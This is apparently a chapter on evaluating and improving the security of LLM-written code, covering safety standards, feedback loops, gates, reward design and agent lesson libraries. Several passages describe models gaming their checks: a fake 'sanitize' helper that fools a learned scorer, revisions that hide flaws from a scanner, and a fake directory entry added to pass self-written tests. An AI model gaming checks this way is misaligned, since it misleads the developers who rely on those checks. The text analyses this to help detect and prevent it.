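Engineers and legislators have already set limits of both kinds. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Each level is a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, or for dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

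| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean tests for a 95% limit at the top of the per-demand range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 30,000 |

The last column isn't part of the standard. It applies the 3/n limit for random tests without a failure.

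The limit on the pfd should depend on the danger. If a boiler reaches a dangerous pressure once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100, an explosion should occur about once in 1,000 years. If the owner can accept only one explosion in 10,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Calculating the limit this way is better than picking a round number, and it works equally well for other programs.

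However, passing 300 random tests doesn't make a generated program SIL 2. The ranges apply to the complete safety function, including its sensors and valves. For software, the standard mainly specifies how to develop and check it, with stricter methods at higher levels. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a continuously running program has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would take about 34,000 years of running without a dangerous failure. A team that wants to use model-written code in a safety function would therefore need evidence of how the code was specified, reviewed and verified, as well as test results.

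The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and, as adopted, applies in full from December 2027. Annex I requires manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment and where applicable, to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions.

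That requirement is pass-or-fail and doesn't depend on a probability or an amount of money. Suppose a company wants to sell program A, and an exploit test has just succeeded against it. The chance of a flaw is now 1, so the expected loss is 0.02 × €50,000, or €1,000 a year. If the repair costs €2,000 and the company plans to withdraw the program after a year, leaving the flaw in is cheaper on expected loss. But on a plain reading of the Act, the company has to fix the flaw before putting the program on sale, assuming the exploit would also work in practice.

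A high estimate of risk, such as a 90% chance that an unexamined logging function allows forged entries, probably doesn't count as a "known" vulnerability under the Act, whereas a successful exploit does. This distinction alone would reward companies for not looking for vulnerabilities, but the Act also requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their products and to test and review their security regularly. A manufacturer that sells model-written code would find it hard to defend skipping a one-line test for a weakness that nearly every model is known to produce.

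## Using risk findings to regenerate a program

A team that rejects a program usually still needs one that does the job, so the obvious next step is to tell the model what went wrong and ask again. A pipeline can automate this. After the model writes a program, the pipeline runs the functional tests and scores the risk. If it finds a problem, it sends the findings and the code back to the model, which returns a revised program. The pipeline then runs the same checks on the revision and keeps the better version. The model's parameters don't change, so it may well make the same mistake on the next task.

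It is easy to skip the check on the revision, but a loop without one can make good code worse.

### One round with the log function

Suppose the pipeline runs two tests on the log function. The functional test from earlier sends "Order 118 shipped". The security test repeats the forged-entry attack and checks that the file gains only one line. The original function passes the functional test and fails the security test, so it scores (1, 0).

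The pipeline returns the code with a short finding: a message containing a line break produced two log entries instead of one. The model replies with this version:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
    safe = msg.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {safe}\n")
```

The new version scores (1, 1), and the pipeline keeps it.

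The model could instead have returned a function that rejects any message containing a non-letter character. That would stop the forgery, but it would also reject "Order 118 shipped" and score (0, 1). The pipeline should discard this version and start the next attempt from the original. Otherwise the model would revise a program that no longer logs orders.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, built this rule into a system called SecGent. If f and s are the results of the functional and security tests, a revision y′ replaces the current program y only if

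$$f(y')\ge f(y),\qquad s(y')\ge s(y),\qquad f(y')+s(y')>f(y)+s(y)$$

The revision must pass every test the current program passes and at least one that the current program fails. SecGent discards revisions that pass only the same tests, so the code doesn't change without a reason.

Al Mamun and Uddin's worked example has the same flaw as the log function. The model's first version copied line breaks and tabs from the message into the log entry. Given the failed test, the model replaced them with spaces, and SecGent kept the revision.

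### What to send back to the model

A number such as "risk 0.9" lets the pipeline compare two versions, but it gives the model almost no information for fixing the code. An analyser's message points to a line and names a rule. A failing attack input shows what an attacker would send and what the program did with it.

Liang and colleagues tested whether it matters how failed tests are presented. They used 465 programs that five models had written for 31 Python tasks, and tried each feedback method on the same starting programs. One method returned the raw logs of every failed test. Another returned at most two failures at a time, security failures first, each with a short description of what the program should have done. Under both methods, 252 of the programs failed a visible test and went back for revision.

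Liang and colleagues then measured the results with a separate set of hidden tests. Using the raw logs led to 83 successful repairs but broke three programs that had been working and secure. Using the structured summaries led to 80 and broke none. Compared program by program, the two methods tied 453 times and each did better six times. None of the study's comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and 31 tasks are too few to detect a small difference. A team can probably use whichever format is easier to produce.

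The model may repair only the failures that the visible tests reveal. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one, which might use a different encoding or form of the attack. The loop can't help with these programs because it has no failure to report. In one group, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so none went back for revision, but 18% failed the hidden tests.

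A team can use the tests as a specification by showing them to the model before it writes any code, instead of waiting for a failure. In the same study, this raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points on average. The share rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the test was in the model's prompt. Without the tests in the prompt, the models wrote 213 programs that passed all the visible tests, and 12 of these failed a hidden test. With the visible tests in the prompt, 389 programs passed them, and 73 of these failed a hidden test. Including the tests therefore produced more programs that passed both the visible and hidden tests (316 compared with 201), but also more that passed only the visible ones.

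**Models tend to act on an analyser's warning even when it wrongly flags something the task requires.** *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* gives an example from BaxBench, whose tasks require the server to accept connections from outside its own machine. A Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. In 79 of 83 cases where the application had worked before, the models removed the setting, despite a prompt to give the task priority.

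After that, neither customers nor attackers could reach the application. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that an exploit could break fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that both worked and were secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. A gate that ran the functional tests would have rejected these revisions. Filtering out such alerts before the model sees them would also avoid the wasted calls.

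### Sending findings during generation

The BaxBench results come from a method called Steering, which runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line. If a rule fires, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue. If the same warning comes back, the model starts over, because an early choice such as an imported library may be causing the problem. For the log function, an analyser with a suitable rule would interrupt generation at the line that writes the message.

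Steering uses few tokens because it regenerates only part of the program. On RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks chosen because analysers raise alerts on their solutions, it was one of three methods that significantly improved DeepSeek's code:

| Method | Working and secure | Output tokens compared with one unguided program |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 1 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| Self-Refine: the model criticises its own code, without an analyser | 63.5% | 18.3 |
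| FDSP: the model turns the analyser's report into several candidate repairs | 66.2% | 9.8 |

Self-Refine got nearly the same result without an analyser, so the analyser's main benefit here was lower cost. However, steering took 9.6 times as long as unguided generation on these tasks, because the pipeline kept stopping to run the analyser and restart the request.

Two older Qwen models didn't improve significantly with any of the methods on any of the three benchmarks. The larger one had some success with simple substitutions, such as switching to a safer XML parser, but both often broke the program when a repair required restructuring. A team with a weaker model should therefore send it only the warnings that have a simple local fix.

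### Ten rounds of improvement without findings or a gate

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied what happens when a model keeps revising code and nothing checks the result. They started with ten C and Java programs in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times, without giving it any risk findings. Each revision replaced the previous version and became the input for the next request.

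The researchers repeated this with four styles of prompt, which gave 400 versions. They checked these with static analysers and by hand.

| The prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| More features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In the second round, one database function lost its protection against SQL injection when the model simplified how the function built queries. Prompts that asked for better security did the least damage, but the code still became less secure over the ten rounds. Only 27% of the rounds with those prompts made the code more secure overall, and most of these were among the first three. The model often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own or added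 layers of protection that didn't fit together.

The paper's abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This number is hard to interpret because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The comparison must start from a later round, but the paper doesn't say which, so the totals in the table are easier to rely on.

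Shukla and colleagues also found that more complex versions had more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.64. A 10% increase in complexity went with 14.3% more vulnerabilities (95% interval 10.7% to 17.9%). The link remained after they controlled for prompt style and the number of rounds. The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression treats 400 versions of ten programs as independent.

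The correlation is a good reason to look closely at any revision that adds a lot of code to fix a small problem, but it doesn't prove that complexity causes vulnerabilities. A request for password recovery, for example, adds both code and a new way to attack the program.

### Why the same loop can repair poor code and damage good code

Loops that return findings to the model have had better results. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) tested five open-weight models on 1,404 tasks in eight languages. After each attempt, CyberSecEval's static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, listed the weaknesses it found. In each of three rounds, the model revised its code using its earlier attempts and the findings on them.

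The share of programs that the detector classified as secure rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds. The first round added 6.0 points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. For QwenCoder, the best model, the first round repaired nearly 8% of all programs (about 110) and introduced flaws into fewer than 1% (at most 14). In later rounds, the share with new flaws rose to between 1% and 2%.

The two studies started with different code, so the findings may not explain the whole difference between their results. Shukla and colleagues' programs had no known flaws, so they could only stay the same or get worse. About 29% of the programs in the Reflexion study were insecure at the start, which left a lot of room for improvement.

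Suppose each round repairs 25% of the insecure programs and breaks 2% of the secure ones. A batch that starts 30% insecure falls to 24% after one round and eventually settles at about 7%. A batch that starts with no insecure programs rises to the same 7%. In general, if a round repairs a share r of the insecure programs and breaks a share g of the secure ones, the insecure share approaches

$$\frac{g}{g+r}$$

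Useful findings increase r, and a gate reduces g. If the gate catches 80% of newly introduced flaws, 0.4% of secure programs break each round, and the insecure share of both batches settles at about 1.6%. The pipeline can also leave a program unchanged when there are no findings to return. This would have prevented most of the revisions to Shukla and colleagues' programs.

In practice, r falls over time because the easiest flaws disappear first. This fits the shrinking gains in the Reflexion study and is why a loop needs a stopping rule. Datta and colleagues recommend one round by default and further rounds only for programs that are still insecure. They would stop when the net gain becomes small or when the loop breaks almost as many programs as it repairs. Shukla and colleagues suggest at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. These recommendations come from loops without a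 gate, but unlimited rounds aren't safe with a gate either, because each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests.

### A gate is only as good as its tests

Al Mamun and Uddin's results show how much a gate depends on its tests. SecGent is given no tests, so the model writes one functional and one security test for each task before it writes any code. SecGent helps by retrieving the five CWE entries that seem most relevant to the task. The tests then stay fixed, and the model receives only the failures they produce.

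The researchers ran SecGent on CWEval with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four open-weight models, which wrote 2,975 programs in all. The gate kept 291 revisions. According to CWEval's tests, which the loop never used, 71 of the revised programs became both working and secure, while 11 that had been both working and secure stopped being so. The net gain was 60 programs, or about 2% of the total.

Most of this gain came from using the functional test to repair broken code, even though the system's purpose was security. Of the 71 successes, 66 started with programs that didn't work, including some that didn't compile. Only 10 programs became secure without also gaining functionality.

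Four of the 11 regressions were on the Python log injection task. The original programs had passed CWEval's tests but failed a security test the model had written. The model changed the code to pass its own test, and the new version failed CWEval's tests. In another case, a generated test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name. The model added a fake entry to the output, and the gate accepted it because both generated tests now passed.

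Checking the tests first can prevent some of these mistakes. For two of their benchmarks, Liang and colleagues accepted a set of tests only if a secure program passed all of them and a working but vulnerable program failed at least one security test. The repaired and original log functions could be used for this check.

### Best-of-n sampling and equal budgets

A loop that revises a program three times uses four model calls. With the same four calls, a developer could generate four separate programs and keep the best one, which is called *best-of-n sampling*. With a risk ranker, the pipeline discards the programs that fail the functional tests, scores the others for risk and keeps the one with the lowest score, without telling the model what was wrong.

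Suppose each working program for a task has a 40% chance of being vulnerable, and the ranker is the earlier scanner, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80. A single working program is secure 60% of the time. If the pipeline has four working programs and keeps one that the scanner doesn't flag, the result is secure about 74% of the time.

Suppose a feedback loop uses four calls and produces a secure program 70% of the time. It seems to add 10 points over a single call, but it is 4 points worse than four samples with a mediocre scanner. Many papers report only the comparison with a single call.

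With this scanner, taking more samples cannot raise the figure above 75%, because a quarter of the unflagged programs are vulnerable. Sampling also works badly when the model nearly always makes the same mistake. If 90% of its log functions allow forged entries, four samples have only a 34% chance of including a secure one. If the model repairs the function half the time when given an example of a forged entry, one sample and one revision have a 55% chance of producing a secure one. A revision is a better use of a call than a new sample only when it is more likely to produce an acceptable program.

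*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) made this comparison on a large scale. It first reviews 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of ways to make generated code more secure, efficient or maintainable. About 76% of the results show an improvement in the quality the technique targeted. But 28% don't report the effect on correctness, and only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than their target. Few studies gave the competing methods the same amount of compute.

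Language models did the initial screening and data extraction for the review, and Kadam checked their decisions. A second person, who had not seen the models' answers, disagreed with about a fifth of the sampled judgments on whether a technique had helped, so the percentages are approximate.

Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls (four, eight or sixteen), and compared them with best-of-n sampling using a ranker that gave weight to analyser findings. On measures that the ranker didn't optimise, including CWEval and BaxBench, best-of-n matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-refinement, a reviewer agent and retrieval in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons. Much of these techniques' improvement over a single call therefore comes from making more calls.

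In the largest test, Kadam compared 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 beat a single call on their main target. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, and 22 did worse.

Of the 66 techniques, one looked better than best-of-n, 22 looked worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. If all 66 were exactly as good as best-of-n, a 95% interval for each would still make one or two look better by chance, and one or two look worse. The single better result is therefore no evidence that any of the techniques is better, but 22 worse results are far more than chance would produce.

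This is strong evidence against assuming that an elaborate loop is worth the extra effort, but it comes from one author, and the results for the 66 techniques come from one mid-sized model. The techniques target efficiency and maintainability as well as security. An overall comparison may hide particular weaknesses, such as log injection, where feedback helps more.

SecGent's results suggest that information matters more than the number of samples when a model keeps making the same mistake. With plain prompts, Gemma 4 26B wrote at least one working and secure program in five attempts on 64% of CWEval's tasks. With SecGent, its single program was working and secure 77% of the time. SecGent also beat five plain attempts for three of the other four models, even though the comparison assumes someone could always pick the right program from the five.

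However, SecGent tells the model about relevant weaknesses before it writes any code. When the researchers added CWE entries to the ordinary prompt, at least one of Gemma's five attempts was both working and secure on 80% of tasks. Five attempts with this prompt succeeded more often than SecGent's single program for all four open-weight models, though not for Claude. This result assumes that the right program is always picked from the five, which no real ranker would manage, but SecGent can also use up to nine calls to produce its one program. The fairest comparison for any loop is best-of-n sampling with the same information in the prompt. Kabanov's combination of a threat model and a security review needs the same comparison.

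Best-of-n can also reduce correctness. On two Gemma models in Kadam's study, more samples led to worse results on hidden tests, as Stroebl and colleagues' work on imperfect tests would predict. In one case, the loop with analyser feedback did even worse, losing up to 9.94 points on HumanEval+ despite a gate based on the public tests. No technique changed correctness significantly on newer programming contests, so Kadam thinks much of this loss is specific to HumanEval+, which models may have seen in training.

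### Why success needs a separate detector

A loop changes the code until its detector reports no flaws, so a clean report is weak evidence that the code is safe. In the earlier set of 1,000 working programs, the scanner flagged 240 of the 400 vulnerable programs and 120 clean ones. The loop sends these 360 programs back to the model until the scanner flags none of them. Suppose the model repairs half of the 240 vulnerable programs and rewrites the other half so that the flaw remains but the scanner no longer detects it.

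The vulnerability rate measured by the scanner has fallen from 36% to zero, but the true rate has fallen only from 40% to 28%. The 280 programs that are still vulnerable are the 160 that the scanner missed at the start and the 120 whose flaws it can no longer detect.

The usual correction for a detector's errors doesn't help. With no programs flagged, the formula gives

$$\frac{0+0.80-1}{0.60+0.80-1}=-0.50$$

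The formula gives an impossible rate of minus 50% because it still assumes that the scanner catches 60% of vulnerable programs. The loop has removed every program the scanner can catch, so the scanner's sensitivity on the remaining vulnerable programs is zero.

The detector that gives feedback must therefore not be the only one that measures success. The same applies to the ranker in best-of-n sampling and the tests in a gate, because they also determine which programs are kept. Any second detector should work differently from the first. When Semgrep guided the models in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Bandit also reported fewer warnings, but this is weak confirmation because the two analysers share rules for the most common problems. An exploit test would be a better check than Bandit.

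That study shows the effect of breaking the rule. It tested four analyser-guided methods on each of three models using the RiskyPy tasks, which gave 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and had no analyser warnings rose significantly in every comparison, by 12 to 48 points. When a separate judge decided which programs were secure, only two of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement.

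The largest increase came from DeepSeek with a version of FDSP that used Semgrep. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 10% to 58%, while the share that worked and that a language model judged secure rose from 52.5% to 61.6%, which wasn't significant. One reason is that about half of the working programs with warnings were already secure, so removing those warnings didn't improve their security. The language model agreed with each of two human experts only about 73% of the time, so it may have missed some real improvements, but it is unlikely to have missed most of a 48-point increase.

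Kadam likewise found that the loop with analyser feedback beat best-of-n only on the number of issues its own analyser counted. A model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-n's for all four models. Among the 66 techniques, those aimed at security reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

In the Reflexion experiment, ICD both provided the feedback and measured the outcome, so the rise to 79.4% shows only that more programs had no ICD warnings. The study had no functional tests, so a revision that deleted the risky feature would have counted as a repair. The true improvement could be much smaller than 8.7 points.

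For the log function, a team could use the line-break test in the loop and hold back a test with a carriage return. If the final version fails the held-back test, the team should show that failure to the model, but the test then becomes part of the loop, and the team needs a new held-back test to measure the next version.

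## Using risk scores to train later models and guide self-improving agents

A feedback loop doesn't change the model, so developers need another method to make improvements last. They can train the model on risk scores, give an agent written lessons to read before each task, or keep a population of programs and build new ones from the best. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent from changes to the programs it writes, and notes that deeper changes to an agent are harder to trace and reverse. For example, a team can delete a bad lesson from a text file, but may have to train a model further to remove a bad behavior.

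### Turning a risk score into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model, or *policy*, writes several programs for a task, and a scoring procedure gives each program a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The simplest reward that includes security is a weighted average:

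$$r(y)=(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{func}}(y)+\lambda\,r_{\text{sec}}(y)$$

Here y is the program, r_func is the share of functional tests it passes, and λ is the weight on security. The security term r_sec is 1 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. With λ = 0.5, the forgeable log function earns 0.5 and the repaired one earns 1. An empty function, which fails every test but can't be exploited, also earns 0.5. With a larger λ, the empty function would earn more than the forgeable one.

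A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each program with the others written for the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes programs with a positive A more likely. If every program in a group has the same flaw, they all get the same security score, so the score has no effect on A. When 90% of the log functions a model writes are forgeable, there is a 43% chance that all eight programs in a group have this flaw, and such a group provides no training signal about forgery. The security score therefore has the least effect on the mistakes a model makes most consistently.

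### Rewards for code that does almost nothing

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small DeepSeek model on competition problems, with a reward that weighted function at 0.6 and security at 0.4. The security score came from Bandit and was 1 for code without warnings. The model rarely passed any tests, so they also gave partial credit for function: 0.2 if the code was valid Python, 0.4 if it also ran without an error, and 0.6 if it also printed anything, with the rest for passing tests.

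Partial credit helps a struggling model learn, but it also rewards trivial code. A one-line program that prints 0 would receive 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, while a program that passes every test but scores zero for security would receive 0.6.

The pilot experiment says little about whether the security term works, because Bandit found nothing in any of the code that four versions of the model wrote for 20 test problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on a single problem. Its average reward was 0.41, and the other three versions averaged 0.40. Almost all of that was the security score for programs that didn't work. (These averages seem to leave out the partial credit, since valid syntax alone should have brought even the 45% version to about 0.45.)

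Sijwali and Saha had earlier compared three larger models on similar problems, and the models that solved fewer problems had cleaner code. DeepSeek-6.7B solved 14.3% of the problems, and 96.3% of its programs had no security findings. StarCoder2-7B solved 1.3%, and 99.7% of its programs had no findings. About 80% of StarCoder2's programs weren't valid Python, so there was little in them for an analyser to flag.

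### A learned scorer with a length check

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) designed a reward called SecCoderX that penalises empty code. They considered it too expensive to write tests for all 24,000 training tasks, so they compared each new program with the one the model had written for the same task before training. A second model, trained on labelled examples of vulnerable code, checked each new program for the weakness that its task was likely to produce.

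The full reward is

$$r=r_{\text{fmt}}+r_{\text{vul}}+r_{\text{len}}+r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format term r_fmt is 1 for a correctly formatted answer. The security term r_vul is 2 if the scorer finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or more than 50% longer. The structure term r_ast measures how closely the structure of the two programs matches, from 0 to 1.

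Applied to the log function, with assumed values for structural similarity and a scorer that makes no mistakes, the formula gives these rewards:

| Program | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, forgeable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repair that adds one line | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Empty function | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Repair that adds two lines | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

The product at the end, the interaction term, gives a large bonus to secure code of about the right length and turns an empty function's security score into a penalty. But the original log function has only three lines, so a sound repair that adds two lines makes it 67% longer and gets a lower reward than the empty function. The length limits work better for longer programs. The reward also doesn't measure whether the program works, so code with the right length and structure can get the maximum reward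 while doing the wrong thing.

Wu and colleagues measured the results with the "effective safety rate", which is the average functional score across all programs, with insecure programs scored as zero. On two security benchmarks, training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average rate from 32.5% to 35.8%. The share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functional score fell by about one point. The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative and corresponds to 3.4 percentage points here. SafeCoder and ProSec, two earlier training methods, lowered the same model's rate to about 20%. On one of the two benchmarks, a language model judged whether the code worked, which makes the functional scores less certain.

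Removing parts of the reward had unexpected effects. Without the length term, the share of secure programs fell by 5.7 points, while functional correctness barely changed. Wu and colleagues suspect that the length term helps by keeping the model's repairs small and local. Without the structural term, functional correctness fell by 5.6 points, but the effective safety rate rose by 0.5 points.

The scorer is fairly weak. On four detection benchmarks, it caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of its flags were correct. If half the programs were vulnerable, it flagged about 55% of the clean ones. Training can still make progress with a scorer like this, but a policy can exploit its many mistakes.

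### How a policy learns to game the score

Suppose a learned scorer accepts any log function that passes its message through a helper called `sanitize`, even if the helper returns the text unchanged. This fake repair never breaks a functional test, because it doesn't change what the function does. A real repair might break the function one time in five. Under the weighted reward with λ = 0.5, the fake repair always gets a reward of 1, while the real one averages 0.9 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). Training will favour the fake repair, even if the model wrote it only occasionally at first.

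Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tried to make this harder with FALCON, a system that runs attacks against the program. A model writes short attack scripts without stating what should happen. For the log function, a script might send a message containing a line break and a distinctive marker. FALCON discards scripts that replace the function under attack or carry out the harmful operation themselves. It runs the rest, records what the program does, and applies fixed rules to check for crashes or signs of a particular weakness, such as the marker appearing at the start of a new log entry.

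A language model can judge the cases that the rules leave undecided, but Le and colleagues didn't use its judgments in training. A program lost its security reward only if a rule confirmed that an attack had succeeded. This protected correct code from false alarms, but a program also got the full security reward when none of the attack scripts produced usable evidence.

On attack inputs from CWEval with known results, the rules missed 2.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 2.3% of safe runs. These rates measure how well the rules judge a given attack, but FALCON can still miss a flaw if its scripts never try an input that exposes it.

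To compare rewards, Le and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 655 tasks, with equal weight on function and security. They changed only the security score. REAL uses a static analyser and SecCodePRM is a learned scorer, and the combined rewards average two scores. The table gives func-sec@1 on 164 other tasks, measured with tests that none of the rewards used:

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
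|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six policies increased the reward they were trained on. But when the 3B model was trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its func-sec@1 eventually fell while its reward kept rising, so a team monitoring only the reward would have kept training as the code got worse.

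Averaging in FALCON's score lowers the security score a fake repair can get. If the repair passes the static analyser but an attack still succeeds, it scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, while a real repair scores 1. The other scorer can also help by distinguishing between programs that none of FALCON's scripts could break. REAL and SecCodePRM both assess code without running it, so the same fake repair may score well on both, which would explain why combining them didn't help.

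With 164 tasks, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Comparing policies on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, but the 2-point gain from adding REAL to FALCON at 7B could still be chance. FALCON's lead of more than 10 points over either older reward is stronger evidence of a real difference. The main comparison doesn't include func@1, so it isn't clear how much of that lead came from more secure code and how much from code that worked more often.

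FALCON can also be gamed. A small model wrote one fixed set of attacks before training began, because writing new ones at every step would have taken a lot of resources. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to others. The results on new tasks suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale, but those tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks.

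Le and colleagues found a similar gap when they used different detectors to guide GPT-5.4-mini through five rounds of repair. When the detector was a language model judging the source code, the share of programs it rated secure rose 16 points, but func-sec@1 on hidden tests did not improve. With FALCON as the detector, the share rated secure rose 33 points and func-sec@1 rose 25 points.

### Lessons that an agent keeps as text

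Most companies that use a model can't change its parameters, but they can change the instructions their agents read. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether coding agents learn from corrections without extra help. In each of 14 sequences, an agent wrote working but insecure code, saw the failing security test and tried to repair the code. It then got another task, in a new session, that invited the same type of weakness.

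Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same Qwen3.6 model, repaired 85.7% of the flaws. They then introduced the same weakness in 26.7% of later attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had not seen the earlier failure. Notes that the agents wrote on request helped with variants of the original task but had no clear effect on other tasks with the same weakness.

Published advice didn't solve the problem either. With all 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a software security non-profit, the rate was 24.2%, not a significant improvement. It fell to 16.7% when the researchers rewrote the relevant principle for the kind of code in question.

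PRECEPT automates that rewriting. It starts with a library of published principles and revises them using the agent's failures, especially programs that worked but failed a security test. A revised principle can specify when it applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. For the log function, a principle might require code that writes outside text to a log to escape every character that can start a new line, while still accepting ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. The last requirement should stop an agent from trying to fix the function by rejecting harmless text such as "Order 118 shipped".

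After each run on the training tasks, separate copies of the model look for the cause of each failure. The library may lack a suitable principle, the agent may not have opened the principle, or the check the principle describes may be too weak. If the code rejects valid input, the principle may be too strict. The model drafts a revision, and PRECEPT reruns the agent with the old and new libraries.

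The revision stays only if the results improve and the share of working code is not clearly more than 3 points below that of the original agent, which has no library. Comparing each revision with the original agent prevents small losses from adding up. A gain of half a standard error can be enough to count as an improvement, and a useless revision would show that much gain on a single measure by chance about three times in ten. The results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the number of revisions accepted.

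Guo and colleagues tested the final libraries on 129 Python tasks. The tasks covered the same 17 weakness types as the training tasks but came from groups of similar problems that the agents hadn't trained on.

| Agent | Working code, before → after | Working and secure | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% | 18.7% → 1.5% |
| Claude Code | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% | 20.3% → 2.9% |
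| Qwen Code | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% | 18.1% → 2.2% |

Here the share of working code didn't fall, so the CVR fell because insecure code became secure. The abstract's figure of "97.1% secure working code" for the weakest agent is the percentage of its *working* code that was secure. About half of all its code still didn't work. When the researchers repeated the 14 sequences and supplied the library for the later tasks, the old weakness returned in 11.5% of attempts.

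An agent can also apply a written lesson where it doesn't fit. One principle was to fill in templates with Python's `str.format`. Codex then used it on web page templates that mark a placeholder with double braces, which `str.format` treats differently, so a greeting came out as "Hello, {Alice}!". Codex failed the functional tests in 72% of the runs in which it opened that principle, compared with 33% of the other runs. The library learned on Python tasks also reduced the share of working code in C, C++ and JavaScript.

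None of the libraries significantly improved security on SusVibes, where agents add features to existing repositories. About half of Codex's code worked, but only 10.5% to 13.5% of the working code was secure, with or without a library. Many of these tasks require knowing how a particular project enforces security, and nearly every security lesson from the training runs concerned a single task. The agent also made a median of 108 tool calls per task, compared with 9 on the shorter tasks, and rarely returned to the library after it started editing. For now, PRECEPT is most promising for teams whose agents write many similar functions in one language.

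### When high-scoring programs become parents

Some systems improve a population of programs instead of the agent that writes them. In AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms, a language model edits existing programs, an evaluator scores the results, and high-scoring programs become the starting points for later edits.

Suppose program A scores 90 on its task with a risk of 0.1, and program B scores 97 with a risk of 0.6. One way to combine the two numbers is to subtract a penalty of w × risk from the score. B still wins if

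$$97-0.6w>90-0.1w\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w<14$$

With w = 10, B scores 91 and A scores 89. With w = 20, A scores 88 and B scores 85. Preferring B can be correct, because w represents how many performance points a program should lose for a flaw that is certain to be present. If that number is below 14, B is the better program.

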